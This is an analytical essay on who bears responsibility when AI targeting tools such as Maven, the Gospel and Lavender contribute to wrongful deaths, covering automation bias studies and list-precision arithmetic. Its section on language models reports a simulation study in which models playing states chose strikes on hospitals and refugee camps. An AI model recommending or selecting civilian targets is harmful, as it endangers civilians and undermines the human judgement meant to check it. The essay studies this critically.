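# Responsibility for upstream AI contributions to lethal and other harm

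## What does it mean for AI to contribute upstream of a strike?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, propose targets, rank them and match them to weapons, often long before anyone orders an attack. If the attack then wrongfully kills someone, several human decisions separate the death from the software and from most of the people who built it, supplied it with data or relied on its output. Military law, international law and moral philosophy sometimes differ on which of these people should answer for the death.

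In a hypothetical case, a program that compares satellite images with phone records flags a two-storey building as an arms store, but the building is a bakery with a family living upstairs. An intelligence analyst reads the entry, sees nothing wrong and accepts it. A planner assigns a bomb and an aircraft. The next day a commander approves the building in a batch of forty targets, and that night a crew drops the bomb on the coordinates it has received.

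The program made an upstream contribution to those deaths. An upstream contribution is an input to a harmful outcome, with at least one human decision between the input and the outcome. Four people acted after the program did, and each could have raised a doubt. But none of them would have considered the bakery if the program had not flagged it.

### Where AI enters the targeting cycle

Armed forces plan most attacks through a targeting cycle, in which they set objectives, find and approve targets, strike them, and assess the result. Each military has its own version. The American one, in the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), has six phases, and staff often work on several at once.

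In the first phase, the commander sets objectives and priorities and decides who may approve targets. AI was little used for this by 2025. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a comparison for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls the use of AI at this level "more of an aspiration than an actuality", but adds that wargaming software may indirectly influence a commander's goals.

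Most upstream contributions come in the second phase, when staff develop and rank targets. They study how the enemy's forces and supplies fit together and identify the parts worth attacking. Subordinate commanders, such as those in charge of air or land forces, then submit target nominations, which are proposals to add a person, building or object to the list of targets the force may attack. The overall commander, or someone with delegated authority, approves the ranked list.

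AI does two jobs in this phase. The first is sorting intelligence. Image-recognition software marks vehicles and buildings, and language software translates and summarises intercepted calls. The second is nominating and ranking targets, for instance by inferring that a man may be a fighter because his daily movements resemble those of suspected fighters. Wood, Robbins and colleagues argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) that people should keep the two jobs apart. They concede that both types of software can make the same mistake, but a nomination lets people offload the decision about who might live or die, while sorted intelligence still leaves them to make it. The distinction is sound, although the difference can be small in practice. In the invented case, the label "arms store" is only a piece of intelligence, but once an analyst believes it, the nomination more or less follows.

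The third phase matches targets to weapons. Blanchard and Bruun report that a US start-up has advertised a chatbot for choosing munitions. In *Beyond Targeting*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) doubt that AI can do this job reliably and propose that it gather facts for experienced planners instead. The International Committee of the Red Cross's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* notes that AI tools for this phase may also help planners pick the weapon that does the least incidental harm to civilians. Some states already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and their commanders treat the estimate as one source of information among several.

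In the fourth and fifth phases the commander assigns forces, and units plan and fly the mission. This process is slow in American air operations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco put the standard interval between a commander's guidance and the first sorties at 72 hours, with the target list locked 36 hours before execution. They propose that AI schedule aircraft, crews and refuelling much as parcel companies schedule deliveries, and that it plan the resupply of ammunition to artillery. Some automation is already in service. The Maven Smart System, the American military's best-known targeting software, sends target details and firing orders to artillery units once a person has approved them. Software can also track a chosen target and alert operators when it reaches a given place.

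A tool that plans ammunition deliveries would contribute to the bakery's destruction only as a lorry driver does, by helping to make the attack possible without affecting which building the crew hit. How much an upstream system matters therefore depends on what it decides or influences, and its distance from the explosion is a poor guide.

The last phase is damage assessment, where analysts work out what the strike achieved. AI tools support this work too, and the results feed the next target list, so a mistake in assessing one strike can become an upstream mistake in the next.

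All of this describes deliberate targeting, where the targets are known in advance. Dynamic targeting handles targets found during current operations, usually within the same 24 hours, and leaves people far less time to check anything.

Older methods also fail, and a fair account has to compare their failures with the new ones. American planners have often built target lists in spreadsheets and slides, with different copies at different headquarters. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco point out that if one office moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from yesterday's copy, civilians may die because of a clerical error. A single shared system would remove that particular risk.

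### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The software in the invented case is a decision-support system, which collects, sorts or analyses information, or recommends options, while a person makes the decision. Such systems long predate modern AI. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) gives the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The program follows a fixed rule, so the same inputs always produce the same answer. Newer systems learn statistical patterns from large amounts of data, and even their users may be unable to tell how an input led to an output. According to Blanchard and Bruun, a decision-support system can describe a situation, predict what will happen, recommend an action, or do any combination of these.

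An autonomous weapon, by contrast, identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention once someone has activated it. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as autonomous weapons. Blanchard and Bruun find two main differences between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, whereas decision-support systems are used throughout the targeting cycle. An autonomous weapon also carries out a targeting decision that people made earlier in general terms ("attack radars of this type in this area"), while a decision-support system informs a person who is deciding about a specific radar or building.

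The second difference affects how an error causes harm. An autonomous weapon that wrongly marks a person or object as a military target will attack unless something stops it, whereas the same error by a decision-support system harms nobody until a person believes it and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons have therefore focused on limiting what, where and for how long they may attack, and on letting operators switch them off. Blanchard and Bruun argue that what matters for decision support is whether users can challenge, correct or disregard the output.

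The two categories describe ways of using a machine as much as types of machine. An operator can move the American Patriot air-defence system from one category to the other by changing a setting. In manual mode, the system detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire at it, while in automatic mode the system fires by itself.

### When approval becomes a formality

A similar shift can happen in decision support without anyone changing a setting. If the commander in the invented case spent ten minutes on the batch of forty, each target would get fifteen seconds, enough time to read a label and perhaps glance at a photograph. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed can combine with automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking or despite contrary evidence, until the operator passively approves whatever the system recommends. They call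 a system used in this way a de facto autonomous weapon. The ICRC calls the operator "a human rubber stamp".

Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it assumes that the software strengthens human judgement. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that such software can instead degrade the judgement on which compliance with the law depends. In September 2026, witnesses told the US Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) argues that most earlier technology only changed the inputs to a human decision, whereas AI "reaches the verdict itself". This overstates the role of decision support in general, because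 a person can still refuse, but it is accurate where nobody has the time or information to do so.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this picture of their own practice. According to an article in *JUSTICE*, the magazine of the International Association of Jewish Lawyers and Jurists, the IDF use AI systems only in the early, intelligence-gathering stage, after which other staff corroborate the intelligence and legal advisers review the proposed attack. Dorsey and Bo (2025), in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle*, draw on reporting about the same military and conclude that the systems increasingly help to identify, select and nominate targets, to a degree that could displace meaningful human involvement. These accounts conflict on the facts, but even if the *JUSTICE* article is right, a system used only at the start can still determine what everyone afterwards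 looks at. The later checks help only if the people doing them have an independent way to find out that, for example, a building proposed as a target is a bakery.

Operators also sometimes use a system for tasks it wasn't designed for. *Designing Lawful Military AI* (Assaad and Dorsey, 2025) notes that Maven began as a tool for analysing video, and that its operators came to use it for targeting by experimenting with it.

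### The rules that govern an attack

The law of war, or international humanitarian law (IHL), regulates how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its principles govern attacks, and the ICRC's *Frequently asked questions IHL and the escalating conflict in the Middle East* (2026) describes them as customary, which means they bind even parties that have not signed the relevant treaties. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Civilians lose this protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker should expect civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require constant care to spare civilians, including every feasible step to verify the target.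 A step is feasible if it is practically possible in the circumstances at the time.

These duties fall on people. The ICRC accepts that commanders may use AI for tasks such as calculating a blast radius, but insists that they treat the output as information and make the legal assessment themselves. It speaks of "reasonable certainty" about the status of a target, and people can be reasonably certain and still mistaken. The deaths at the bakery therefore do not settle whether anyone acted unlawfully, which depends largely on what the analyst and the commander could have checked. Legality is also only part of the decision to strike. In British practice, as Summers describes it, a legal adviser considers whether the force could lawfully hit the target, and a policy adviser considers whether it should.

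Upstream AI systems can also contribute to other harms, such as wrongful detention. A score that puts a man on a target list could as easily put him on an arrest list, and he might then spend months in a camp because of an error in his phone records. The ICRC wants states to review the legality of AI systems that they use in detention operations. Other rules apply to detention, including the Geneva Conventions' protections for prisoners of war and civilians, and human rights law.

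### Kinds of responsibility

A person may be responsible for the bakery in some senses and not in others, but people cannot pass responsibility to the software in any of them. Blanchard and Bruun state the accepted legal position that humans are responsible for legal determinations and cannot transfer that responsibility to a machine.

Moral responsibility concerns whether a person deserves blame. Philosophers usually require that the person had some control over their actions and knew, or could and should have known, what they were doing. The analyst had control. Whether the analyst should have known better depends on what the screen showed and how easy it would have been to look further. A morally responsible person may face blame, feel guilt, or have a duty to explain or make amends, even if no court is involved.

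Disciplinary responsibility requires less. An armed force can punish its members for breaking an order or neglecting a duty, even if no one was hurt. If standing orders told the analyst to find a second source before accepting a flag, the force could reprimand, demote or remove the analyst from the post just for skipping that step.

A criminal conviction is much harder to obtain, and it can mean prison. The prosecutor must prove, to a very high standard, both conduct that the law forbids and a guilty state of mind. For war crimes, that usually means intent or knowledge, though some legal systems also include recklessness. A crew that honestly believed it was bombing an arms store will generally lack that state of mind. People further from the weapon can also be convicted, either for complicity, if they knowingly or purposely helped someone else commit a crime, or under command responsibility,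 if they failed to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their effective control.

The bakery family might prefer to sue for compensation. In a typical claim, they would have to show that the defendant breached a duty of care or sold a defective product, and that this caused their loss. The standard of proof is lower than in a criminal trial, and they would not have to show that anyone intended harm. A software company is easier to imagine as a defendant in a civil case than in a criminal one, though governments and their contractors often have immunities or special defences for acts of war.

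Under the law of state responsibility, a state must answer for breaches of its international obligations through conduct attributable to it, including the conduct of its armed forces. The claimant need not find out whether the analyst, the planner or the commander made the decisive mistake, but must still show that the state broke a rule. An honest and reasonable mistake about the building might not amount to a breach. If there was a breach, the state must stop any continuing violation and make reparation, for example by paying compensation.

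Long chains of contributors make the individual forms of responsibility difficult to apply. In the bakery case, a company chose the training data, an officer set the score above which the program flags a building, the analyst trusted the program, and the commander trusted the analyst. Participants in debates about autonomous weapons call this the "many hands" problem. Blanchard and Bruun expect similar trouble with decision support, because investigators may be unable to reconstruct why a system produced a given output early in the cycle. Each person may have behaved reasonably, given what the others had passed on. When a harm seems to warrant blame but nobody meets the conditions for it, philosophers and lawyers call this a responsibility gap. Compensation from the state does not fill the gap, since a state can owe reparation even if no individual was at fault.

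## What do these systems produce, and where do errors enter?

In the bakery case, everyone who came after the program worked from its two-word label, "arms store". Other systems produce a box around a lorry, a man's name on a list, a summary of intercepted calls or a ranking of aircraft. The checks a careful person could have made depend on which of these outputs they received and what the software based it on. Armed forces keep most of this secret, so the public record is a mix of official statements, leaks and denials, which conflict for some systems.

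### Image detection and data fusion

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because its drones over Iraq and Afghanistan filmed around the clock and collected more video than its staff could watch. Maven's developers trained computer-vision models on images in which people had marked the objects of interest, so that the models could find similar objects in new footage. Given a video or a satellite image, the models draw a box around part of it and add a label such as "vehicle".

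A correct label can still lead to a wrongful death. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the casualty-recording group Airwars, describes a strike in the Syrian village of Barisha during the 2019 American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven's software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show that the men inside were farm labourers.

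The company Palantir supplies the Maven Smart System, which puts detections like this one on a shared map with other intelligence, a process called data fusion. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that the version at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The wider system's sources include drone video, satellite images, troop records and the state of supplies, according to Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*.

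DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes a public demonstration of how people use the map, given by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer. Stanley selected an object on the screen, turned it into a detection with three mouse clicks and moved it into a workflow, where the software proposed ways of attacking it. He said that people used to move detections between eight or nine separate systems. That was slow, but it may have given more people a chance to notice that something was odd.

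### Maven in the Iran campaign

The United States began its air and missile campaign against Iran, Operation Epic Fury, on 28 February 2026. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, during which a primary school in Minab was bombed. In the first 38 days it struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) quotes Stanley crediting Maven with helping to strike all 13,000. Another Pentagon official told the same conference that Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September.

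Senior officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose the weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that Maven and Anthropic's language model Claude suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance.

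Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that people would always decide what to shoot and when. DefenseScoop noted that he did not name the AI systems in use. A former senior defence official told the outlet that viewers of Stanley's demonstration had wrongly concluded that AI was running the war. These statements could all be true, but none of them shows how many of the 13,000 targets software first suggested, or how many of those suggestions were wrong.

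The Pentagon has meanwhile made Maven harder to remove. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to turn the Maven Smart System into a program of record, a formally approved programme with its own place in the defence budget, by the end of September. The memo let officials adjust the timetable if the change would disrupt delivery, and the department has not publicly confirmed that it met the deadline. (An older part of Project Maven became a program of record after moving to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency in 2023, according to Palantir.)

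Feinberg wrote that the new status would create "clear lines of accountability for performance, oversight, and management". From 2022, responsibility had been split between the geospatial agency, which produced the image-recognition models, and Stanley's office, which paid for the software licences and managed the text functions. A bad detection and a bad summary on the same screen could therefore have come from different organisations.

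### Buildings and people: the Gospel and Lavender

Two Israeli systems go beyond marking objects and propose what to attack. The Gospel mainly proposes buildings and other structures in Gaza. The IDF have not disclosed what data the Gospel uses, but outside observers think it combines many kinds of surveillance data. The system sends each recommendation to an analyst, who decides whether to pass it on.

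Before the war of May 2021, the Israeli military found about 50 targets a year in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, who led the IDF until 2023, said that during that war the "machine" of the directorate that uses the Gospel generated 100 a day, and that the military attacked half of them. At that rate, the military would have struck 550 of the directorate's targets in the eleven-day war, but NPR reported that only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck came from the Gospel. Kochavi was therefore probably describing the output of the whole directorate, which has hundreds of soldiers, and not of the software alone. The IDF said in November 2023 that the directorate had identified more than 12,000 targets in the new war, and that figure may also include targets that did not come from the Gospel.

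Most of what the public knows about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and Local Call, two Israeli outlets that shared the testimony with The Guardian. By their account, Lavender processed large amounts of data to find men who resembled known members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men. The IDF reportedly checked a sample of the list, found 90% of it correct, and approved the system for general use in recommending targets. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the names were wrong.

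One officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target. At that rate, one person could go through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. A second officer defended the practice, saying that in wartime nobody has time to investigate every junior militant, so one accepts the software's margin of error.

The IDF dispute this account and deny using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether a person is one. They say that the officers described a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people whom the military may attack, and that IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

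Both the insiders' account and the denial describe a database that combines intelligence on suspected members of armed groups. They disagree about whether software decided who belonged in it, and about whether analysts did the independent work that the directives require. No public document settles either point. The 37,000 names, the 10% and the 20 seconds are serious testimony from several insiders, but no one outside the IDF has been able to reproduce these figures.

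### Language models

A language model takes in text, such as reports, transcripts or a user's question, and produces more text. CSIS reviewed unpublished Palantir documents that list tools for analysing uploaded documents and for building assistants that answer questions from military data. Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, said that language models can find patterns over time in thousands of image detections, and help analysts interpret an enemy's intentions and develop courses of action. An unnamed official at the geospatial agency credited language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold increase in speed from image recognition, but gave no figures for accuracy.

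According to CSIS, these functions ran on Claude until a contract dispute in 2026 led the Pentagon to order its suppliers to remove it. A senior Pentagon official has confirmed that the department depended on a single AI supplier in its classified systems. Claude's role in the Iran campaign is known only from press reports.

Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, also used simulated air conflicts to test which targets language models choose. The study compared three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Each model ran through 30 conflicts, ten in each of three regions. In each conflict, copies of the same model played six fictional countries for 14 turns. On every turn, each country chose three actions from a menu of 30, half of which were strikes. Five of the strike options were against military targets such as an airbase,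 five against dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power plant, and five against civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp.

Llama 3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 all sometimes chose civilian targets. Llama did so at least once in about two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini in about a sixth. The average number of civilian strikes per simulation was 3.47 for Llama, 1.50 for GPT-4o and 0.90 for Gemini, although only the difference between Llama and Gemini was statistically significant. Each simulation contains 252 actions (six countries taking three actions on each of 14 turns), so civilian strikes made up only about 1.4% of even Llama's actions. Strikes on dual-use targets were far more common, at 15 to 17 per simulation for every model.

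The choices also became more harmful as the conflicts went on. Drinkall gave each type of civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks. These tolls ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area. The average expected toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

These results are weak evidence of how often a military assistant would recommend an unlawful attack. The models played governments at war and chose from a menu that included hospitals as targets, and Drinkall acknowledges that having so many strike options may have encouraged aggression. The study had no human players for comparison, and newer models have since replaced all three. The study does show that a model can pick a target plainly labeled as civilian. This error is easier to catch than the one in the bakery case, where the software misidentified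 the building, because a commander would notice a proposal to bomb a hospital. I am less worried about the legality of the frequent strikes on bridges and power plants than about how reasonable each would look on its own to a busy planner.

### Matching weapons to targets

A weapon-matching tool starts from a target that someone has already chosen. It uses the positions and loads of available aircraft, ships and artillery to produce a ranked list of ways to attack it. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations of Maven, users compare the options by time to strike, distance and fuel. Bloomberg reported before the 2023 war that an Israeli tool, Fire Factory, calculates munition loads, assigns targets to aircraft and drones, and proposes a schedule, cutting the work from hours to minutes.

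These tools can affect how many people die in a bakery that has been mistaken for an arms store, although they do not make that mistake. If they rank the options only by time, distance and fuel, they will place a large bomb that can arrive in five minutes above a small one that needs twenty, even if a family lives upstairs.

### Where errors enter

The data may be old. Suppose the building in the invented case was an arms store two years ago, and the baker moved in after the militia left. Software that combines the old report with yesterday's satellite image will show both on the same map. Unless the map displays the date of each, the user has no reason to suspect that the report is out of date. Fresh imagery may not help, because it is hard to tell from above whether a lorry is unloading flour or rifles.

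Labels are another source of error, because software rarely measures the legally relevant fact. No sensor detects membership of an armed group, so developers use a proxy that is easier to observe and tends to go with membership, such as frequent calls to known fighters. But a fighter's brother, doctor and landlord call him too. Even an accurate proxy can be the wrong one. A clerk in a Hamas-run ministry has a real link to Hamas, but is a civilian under the law of war unless he also fights.

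Training examples can make this worse. After the 2021 war, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, reported that the Gospel had data on targets but lacked examples of non-targets, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts had reviewed and rejected. A program trained this way has many examples of arms stores and few of the harmless buildings that resemble them. The institute's vice president hoped that the IDF had since corrected the problem.

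Some errors occur because two databases, each correct, are not linked. An aid agency may have registered a bakery by its street address, while the targeting system stores buildings by coordinates. If nobody has connected the two records, the bakery appears on the map without a warning. Data fusion should reduce this danger, but it can also make the remaining gaps harder to notice, because someone who knows that a map draws on 179 sources may take a missing warning as evidence that none is needed.

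Omissions are difficult to detect because a summary doesn't show what was left out. If a language model invents a weapons delivery, an analyst can look for the original report and fail to find it, but if the model condenses forty pages into one and drops the sentence about bread queues, the analyst has no reason to look for that sentence. Information can also be lost before any text exists, when software decides which recordings reach an analyst. Haaretz reported in 2026, from internal IDF documents, that software on Israeli drones classifies what the cameras record and determines whether to relay it to headquarters.

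Ranking can cause harm even when every entry on a list is accurate. Staff with two hours and 300 nominations will start at the top, so the order determines which targets receive attention and which the force attacks first. A ranking by military value may put a building with a doubtful identification above one whose identification is certain, unless the designers included certainty in the score.

Even a logistics tool can contribute to a targeting error. Suppose a commander has two suspected arms stores to choose from, one of them a bakery. The planning tool shows that the bakery can be struck tonight, but that a fuel shortage would delay a strike on the other building by three days. The tool has then helped to select the bakery, although nobody designed it to select targets. This is more likely when one system combines logistics with targeting. According to Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026),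 Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting.

Reporting from Gaza describes a similar effect with people. Sources told +972 that a tool known as "Where's Daddy?" tracked suspected militants until they returned home, and that the military preferred to bomb junior suspects there because it was easier. Tracking a man to his home makes him easier to find, but it also directs the strike to where his family lives. This changes who else is likely to die, even if the software has correctly identified him as a fighter.

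### How a good detector produces a bad list

The remaining source of error is the small share of fighters among the people screened. Suppose that software screens 100,000 people in a district where 2% are fighters, so that there are 2,000 fighters and 98,000 civilians. The software finds 90% of the fighters and wrongly flags only 1% of the civilians, which is good by most standards. Its list contains 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians. Its precision, the share of entries that are correct, is therefore 1,800 out of 2,780, or about 65%, which means that more than one name in three is wrong.

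The list includes so many civilians because they outnumber fighters by 49 to one, so even a 1% error rate wrongly lists many of them. In a quieter district where only 0.5% of people are fighters, the same software would list 450 fighters and 995 civilians, and precision would fall to 31%. A test result from one place and month may therefore be useless in another.

A supplier could truthfully advertise the software behind the first of these lists as 98.8% accurate, because it classified 98,820 of the 100,000 people correctly. But a program that never flagged anybody would be 98% accurate. The 90% reported for Lavender is more useful because it comes from a sample of the list and so estimates precision directly. To match that precision in the first district while still finding 90% of the fighters, the software could wrongly flag only about one civilian in 490.

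Most such systems give each person a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold above which a name goes on the list. A higher threshold keeps more civilians off the list but also misses more fighters. The table shows how this might work in the first district, using invented rates for the original, strict and loose settings.

| Threshold | Share of fighters found | Share of civilians flagged | Fighters listed | Civilians listed | Precision |
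|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 0.2% | 1,400 | 196 | 88% |
| Original | 90% | 1% | 1,800 | 980 | 65% |
| Loose | 95% | 3% | 1,900 | 2,940 | 39% |

Precision is an average over the whole list, so it understates the share of civilians among the names added when someone lowers the threshold. Moving from the strict setting to the original one adds 400 fighters and 784 civilians, or about two civilians for every fighter. Moving from the original setting to the loose one adds 100 fighters and 1,960 civilians, or almost 20 for every fighter. By then the easiest fighters to identify are already on the list, and most of the new names belong to people who only slightly resemble those fighters.

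The right threshold depends on what happens to the people on the list, so no calculation can determine it. A low threshold might be defensible if analysts will spend a week investigating each name, but not if they will spend 20 seconds. The officers who described Lavender also described pressure to produce more targets, and lowering the threshold is the quickest way to do that. An analyst who receives the longer list cannot tell from the names that anyone has lowered the threshold.

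## Do human reviewers catch the errors?

Armed forces usually answer worries about lists like these by saying that a person checks every entry before anyone attacks. Maven's users can validate the labels that the software applies, so CSIS argues that the system can speed up targeting without any loss of rigour. Officers reportedly reviewed every target in the Iran campaign too, but a Chatham House researcher quoted by the Arms Control Association fears that people "may rely too much on the system" and fail to double-check it.

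### Trusting too much and too little

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice, which psychologists call an error of commission. The analyst makes one by accepting the label "arms store". The bias can also lead a person to do nothing because the machine gave no warning, which is an error of omission. The planner makes one by never asking whether anyone lives upstairs when the map shows no warning.

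In the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, people reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. This can be just as deadly. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, a civilian airliner with 290 people on board. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

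In 2003, by contrast, failures in the Patriot system's automated tracking and identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) puts part of the blame on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Advice to trust the machine less might have saved those three people, but it would not have saved the passengers of Flight 655.

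### What the experiments found

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use such advice in a 2022 survey of 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants saw ten aircraft with some features hidden, and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own country or to an enemy. After most answers, an adviser recommended "friendly" or "enemy" and participants could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. The advice was randomly right or wrong, regardless of the description.

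People with the least knowledge and experience of AI switched after about 20% of the AI's recommendations. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn take this as a sign that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong, so these figures measure willingness to follow advice rather than automation bias.

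The 2026 study by Kahn and colleagues analyzes good and bad advice separately. In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. The study compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. It uses only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a guide to wing and tail shapes.

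The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of these rounds and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages are out of all these rounds, including the ones in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the study estimates that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's changed to match it, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI.

Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the gap, but accept that they cannot prove it. The cadets were volunteers, 45% of those invited, and they took the test three years after the public did. They also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than chance. People who cannot tell the aircraft apart have a good reason to take advice. The adjustment for practice scores should remove some of this effect, but five rounds are a rough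 measure of skill.

The study also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and concludes that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45% figure is probably too high. According to the paper, the count covers only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets playing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in 44% of them, would produce about 519 rounds with any AI advice, and the paper's total is 516, so the count seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, cadets who identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer after the AI agreed were counted as averse to algorithms.

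A less prominent result matters more for targeting. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when they believed the adviser had been extensively tested and trained. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to how often the adviser was right. A supplier's assurance can evidently influence even careful reviewers, whether or not it is true.

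### From aircraft to target lists

Kahn and colleagues call their results the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The results are good evidence that some groups defer to machines more than others, and some evidence that training can reduce this deference. They are much weaker evidence about how many errors reviewers would miss in a real review.

Every participant in the aircraft test committed to an answer before seeing the advice. An analyst reviewing a list of nominations sees the software's verdict first and may never form a separate opinion, which probably makes deference more likely. The test also put the evidence on the screen, whereas in the bakery case the analyst could find nothing in the satellite image to contradict the label, however long they looked.

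The AI in the experiment was wrong about half the time, whereas a fielded system might be wrong only one time in ten. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Improving a system could therefore reduce the errors on its list but make reviewers less likely to catch each one that remains.

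The 8.3% also leaves out anyone who had already made the AI's mistake without its help, because that person had no reason to switch. Such shared mistakes may be common in war. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of a disabled civilian whose unusual gait leads software to flag a threat. If the reviewer also finds the gait suspicious, the error is likely to go unnoticed. This can happen even when the reviewer is careful and does not defer to the software, so a warning about automation bias would not help.

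The experiment also could not measure errors of omission, as Kahn and colleagues acknowledge, because participants always received advice before they could act. It tested individuals with no superior asking for more targets. If staff follow standing procedures that place more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, even officers with excellent judgement will pass on its mistakes.

### How long a proper check takes

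The district list from the previous section contained 1,800 fighters and 980 civilians. At 20 seconds a name, the speed one Israeli officer described, a single reviewer would finish all 2,780 names in about 15 hours. At 30 minutes a name, which might be enough to find and read a second source, the job would take 1,390 hours, or a working week for 35 people.

American figures fall nearer the fast end. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, described Maven as able to make 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026). He also credited a 20-person team using Maven with outperforming the 2,000-strong targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion. If those 20 people shared 1,000 decisions in an hour, each would have 72 seconds per decision. In Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*,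 reviewed in Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), an officer recalled agreeing with the algorithm "in a rapid staccato: 'Accept. Accept. Accept.'"

Kahn and colleagues doubt reports that Lavender's users had only seconds to decide. They think the system's use more likely reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. That would clear the analysts of some of the blame, but if the commanders' threshold put a civilian on the target list, someone would still need to take him off.

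More time doesn't guarantee that reviewers will catch the errors. Suppose the 30-minute reviewers remove half of the civilians and, by mistake, 5% of the fighters. They leave 1,710 fighters and 490 civilians, so about 22% of the remaining names are wrong. The reviewers could reasonably feel they had done well, because 84% of the names they removed belonged to civilians. To reach the 90% precision reported for Lavender without removing more fighters, they would have to find 790 of the 980 civilians, or about four in five.

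A second review of the same quality would cut the error to about 13%, but only if the second team could catch the mistakes the first had missed. If both teams read the same file, with its old report and ambiguous phone records, the second would probably approve most of what the first approved. It is easier to add another sign-off than to find a reviewer who knows the street.

### Maven's accuracy

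Published figures for Maven's accuracy vary widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* cites a rate of about 80% for people, vehicles and buildings a week after combat trials began. Kraus, drawing on Manson's book, reports that early detections in Somalia were wrong more than half the time. The best-known comparison, which The Slop credits to Forbes, puts Maven at about 60% and human analysts at 84%. Airwars reports that Maven's accuracy can fall below 30% in desert terrain.

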